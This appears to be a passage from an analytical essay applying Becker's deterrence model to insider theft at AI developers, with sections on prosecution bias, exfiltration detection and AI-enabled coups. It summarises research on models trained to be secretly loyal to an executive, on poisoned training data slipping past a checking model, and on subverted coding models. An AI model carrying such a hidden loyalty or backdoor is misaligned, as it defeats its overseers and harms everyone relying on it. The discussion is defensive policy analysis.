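Mistaken prosecutions weaken deterrence too, because the threat of prosecution deters an engineer only to the extent that stealing adds to the risk he would face if he were honest. In Fang and Li's closed cases, 30% of defendants with Chinese names were acquitted or had their charges dismissed, compared with 18% of the others. Fang and Li conclude that prejudice may have led prosecutors to charge Chinese suspects on weaker evidence. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, had already found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent, but allowed that some of the causes could be benign.

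### Becker's model

Six years before his paper with George Stigler on bribery, Gary Becker treated crime as a choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, his model says that punishment deters someone when the chance of it, *p*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*, exceeds the gain from the crime, *G*:

*p* × *L* > *G*

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer would lose $4 million if punished, counting her earnings, her shares and the value she puts on her freedom. She thinks the chance of punishment is 50%, so her expected loss is $2 million. That is enough to deter her from taking a $1 million bribe, but not from using stolen files to found a company in which her stake would be worth $10 million. If she thought the chance was 90%, her expected loss would be $3.6 million, which would deter her from taking a larger bribe but still not from founding the company.

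This assumes that she keeps the gain even if she is punished. If punishment also destroys the gain, the rule is the same as for the bribe and the unvested shares, and the threat works when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

| Chance of punishment | Expected loss | $10m stake, if she keeps it | $10m stake, if punishment destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2m | Not deterred | Not deterred (expects to gain $5m) |
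| 90% | $3.6m | Not deterred | Deterred (expects to gain $1m) |

In the last column, she changes her mind at a chance of about 71%. Fang and Li reason the same way in their model of spies and prosecutors, where a bigger prize requires a higher chance of prosecution to offset it.

Taking away the gain can therefore deter an insider more than a longer prison sentence. The State Department's sanctions on Ding's start-up work this way, since few investors want shares in a company that may be cut off from American banks. The sanctions came too late to influence Ding, whose lawyers had already told the court that the company was defunct, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. But they may have more effect on the investors whom the next engineer approaches.

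### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment deters someone who is indifferent to risk as much as doubling the punishment does. A government could then save money on investigators by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity, which would make sense if offenders liked taking risks.

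Later evidence supports the people with experience of the courts. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found far more consistent support for the idea that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. The studies mostly show the effect of a higher chance of being caught, and provide much less evidence about the chance of conviction afterwards. Nagin found little reason to think that lengthening already long sentences deters many more people.

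Most of that research concerns street crime and the police. An engineer who copies files for a year has more time than a burglar to look up the penalty, so its severity might matter more to her. But she also has more to lose before she is sentenced. Ding's lawyers argued that publicity and the end of his career would already deter others. The judge still thought prison necessary, and both could be right. If most of the $4 million in the example is lost pay and shares, she loses most of it as soon as her employer identifies her, and a few more months in prison add little to that loss.

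Staff also have to believe that the company would catch them. Employers like to keep their monitoring secret so that nobody can evade it, but monitoring can't deter staff who don't know about it. A developer can instead tell staff that it reviews every bulk download and dismisses people who cannot explain one, but keep secret how its software recognises a suspicious download.

### People whom the threat may not reach

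The deterrence model works best for someone who wants money and has a comfortable life to lose. Someone who acts out of conviction, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did, may count benefits to the whole world as part of the gain. Suppose an employee believes that giving his company's AI model to a rival state would lower the probability of a war that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points. By his own estimate, he would save 1,000 lives on average. If he sincerely believes this, no sentence under the Economic Espionage Act could outweigh it. Doubt about the belief itself, or about whether the plan would work, can stop him.

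A coerced employee will comply if the harm his handler threatens, multiplied by the chance that the handler carries it out, seems worse than the expected punishment. Heavier sentences might deter him beforehand, but once he has complied they give the handler more leverage, because exposure could mean 15 years in prison rather than two. American courts recognise duress as a defence, but generally only when the defendant faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable way out. A threat to a parent's pension in another country would hardly qualify. A coerced employee would have more reason to come forward if he could expect leniency for doing so.

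Someone with a grievance may care very little about what happens years from now. Ding made his first uploads in May 2022 and was sentenced in September 2026. To use invented numbers again, if an angry employee discounts a loss by half for each year it is delayed, a $4 million loss four years away feels like $250,000. A 50% chance of punishment reduces that to $125,000, while the satisfaction of revenge is immediate. Joshua Schulte's 40-year sentence for leaking the CIA's hacking tools came almost eight years after the theft. His case can't show that such sentences generally fail to deter, because there is no record of the angry employees who thought of prison and calmed down.

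Defendants who flee abroad avoid much of the punishment. Thirty-three of Fang and Li's 419 defendants were fugitives, 24 of them with Chinese names. For someone with a family, a job and perhaps a hero's welcome waiting in another country, as Abdul Qadeer Khan had in Pakistan, the chance that matters is the chance of being caught before boarding the plane. But fleeing has drawbacks, and it does not prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former employee of Texas Instruments, stayed in China for years after prosecutors indicted her in 2008. In 2013 South Korean officials detained her at the border on an Interpol notice. She returned to the United States to face trial, and a jury acquitted her on every count.

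### Power, the motive MICE leaves out

None of the four MICE motives clearly covers someone who wants control over other people. Charney and Irvin would probably classify that desire as ego. But a person who wants admiration needs others to know what he has done, whereas power can be greater when nobody knows who has it. Money is also a poor explanation for the chief executive of an AI developer, who may have more than he could spend.

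The motive matters here because a successful seizure of power could put the person who carried it out beyond the reach of the law. Fuchs could change the world and still go to prison. Someone who controlled the courts, or the systems on which the government depended, might never face a trial. If *s* is the chance that his plan succeeds, *V* is what success is worth to him and he can be punished only if it fails, he goes ahead when:

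*s* × *V* > (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*

As *s* rises, the penalty affects fewer of the possible outcomes. A heavier sentence has no effect in the outcome that everyone else has most reason to fear.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The head of a developer could train models to be secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help to build. If the armed forces and the government later relied on these models, he could take control through them. Davidson and his colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI helping with a coup, and shared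 oversight so that no individual has sole command of the most capable systems.

Banerjee and Aarne make the narrower argument that a sudden leap in capability could expose executives to unprecedented temptation. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews, so the ordinary checks on insiders are weaker for them. They cite as precedents the frauds at Theranos and Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These cases support the point about weak internal checks, but they are poor evidence that leaders escape the law. Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos and Jeffrey Skilling of Enron both went to prison, though only after the deceptions had collapsed.

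It is also unclear which law a secret loyalty would break, since installing one need not involve stealing a trade secret. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where no foreign government is involved, but say that courts have not tested it on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not broken one part of that act when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. Another part, which forbids intentionally damaging a computer's data or programs, might fit better, but a chief executive could argue that he had authorised the change himself.

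One objection to this scenario is that a chief executive seldom edits training data, so he would probably need help. His helpers would still be subject to the law, even if he hoped to escape it. If he needed five engineers and each had a one in five chance of reporting him, the plan would stay secret about a third of the time (0.8^5). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why protecting whistleblowers could matter more than the length of a leader's sentence. The objection weakens as models take over more of the work of building models.

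Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a capable system does not automatically have power, and that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, it would be a long time before anyone put a loyal model in charge of anything important, and investigators would have longer to find it. That seems a good reason to think a coup is not imminent, though a weaker one if governments are rushing to match a rival.

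### How much of the value a thief can capture

An insider deciding whether to steal a transformative asset weighs the punishment against his own gain, which is usually a small part of what the asset is worth. A frontier model might be worth billions of dollars to a state, far more than any employee has to lose, but prosecution could still deter the theft.

In 2006 Joya Williams, a Coca-Cola employee, and two accomplices tried to sell the company's secrets to Pepsi for $1.5 million. Pepsi reported them, and Williams received eight years in prison. People who sell stolen secrets cannot be sure that a buyer isn't an undercover agent, and they cannot sue a buyer who refuses to pay. They also cannot prove that the secrets are good without revealing some of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that this last problem makes information awkward to sell even when the sale is legal.

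Still, low prices in past cases partly reflect what sellers were willing to accept. A sale is possible whenever the buyer will pay more than the seller needs to make up for the risk. A seller who needs $3.6 million will not reach a deal with a buyer who values the secret at $3 million. If the buyer values it at $5 billion, doubling the seller's expected punishment only raises the required price to $7.2 million, which the buyer can easily afford. Heavier penalties can therefore stop the sale of ordinary secrets while having little effect on the sale of a transformative one, as long as the buyer understands its value and the seller trusts the buyer.

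An insider who starts a company with stolen files avoids much of the trouble of selling them. He can offer investors his own work and keep the files to himself, as Ding did, so nobody has to inspect stolen goods. His gain can also grow with the value of what he took. The argument that thieves capture little of the value is therefore weakest for founders.

Deterrence can also be worth having even if it fails with some people. Most insiders are not fanatics, and the threat of prosecution seems likely to discourage many who are merely tempted. In the earlier example, 1,000 people each have a one in a thousand chance of giving away a secret, which makes a leak 63% likely. If the threat of prison reduced each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance of a leak would fall to about 10%. In practice, the threat would have much less effect on the few most determined people, who account for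 a large share of the risk.

### Stopping the transfer before it succeeds

Detection can stop an insider from finishing a copy of the model, which punishment cannot retrieve afterwards. The prospect of being stopped can also deter insiders motivated by ideology, because it reduces the chance that their sacrifice achieves anything. If a developer stopped three out of four attempts in time, an employee would have to value the result four times as much as if none were stopped to accept the same risk of punishment.

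Model weights are large, so defenders have time to detect a theft. If a model takes up one terabyte and only 20 gigabytes a day can leave the servers where it is stored, a thief would need 50 days to copy it, and a weekly check of the logs would catch him with no more than 14% of the file. (Both figures are invented, and a developer that serves many customers would find a strict limit harder to enforce.) Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect this way because the important part may be only a few pages long. xAI says that it found Xuechen Li's copying only after he had left the company. Developers have to protect these secrets more by limiting who can read them.

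A secret loyalty has to survive training and testing before it is useful, so a developer has time to find it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and digital signatures on each saved version of a model, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the weights. Signatures would not expose poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a model checking the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

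If the tampering goes unnoticed until after release, convicting the insider repairs very little of the damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine foreign agents subverting a coding model, and researchers finding out only nine months after its release. By then companies and government agencies have used the model to write much of their software and can no longer tell which parts are safe.
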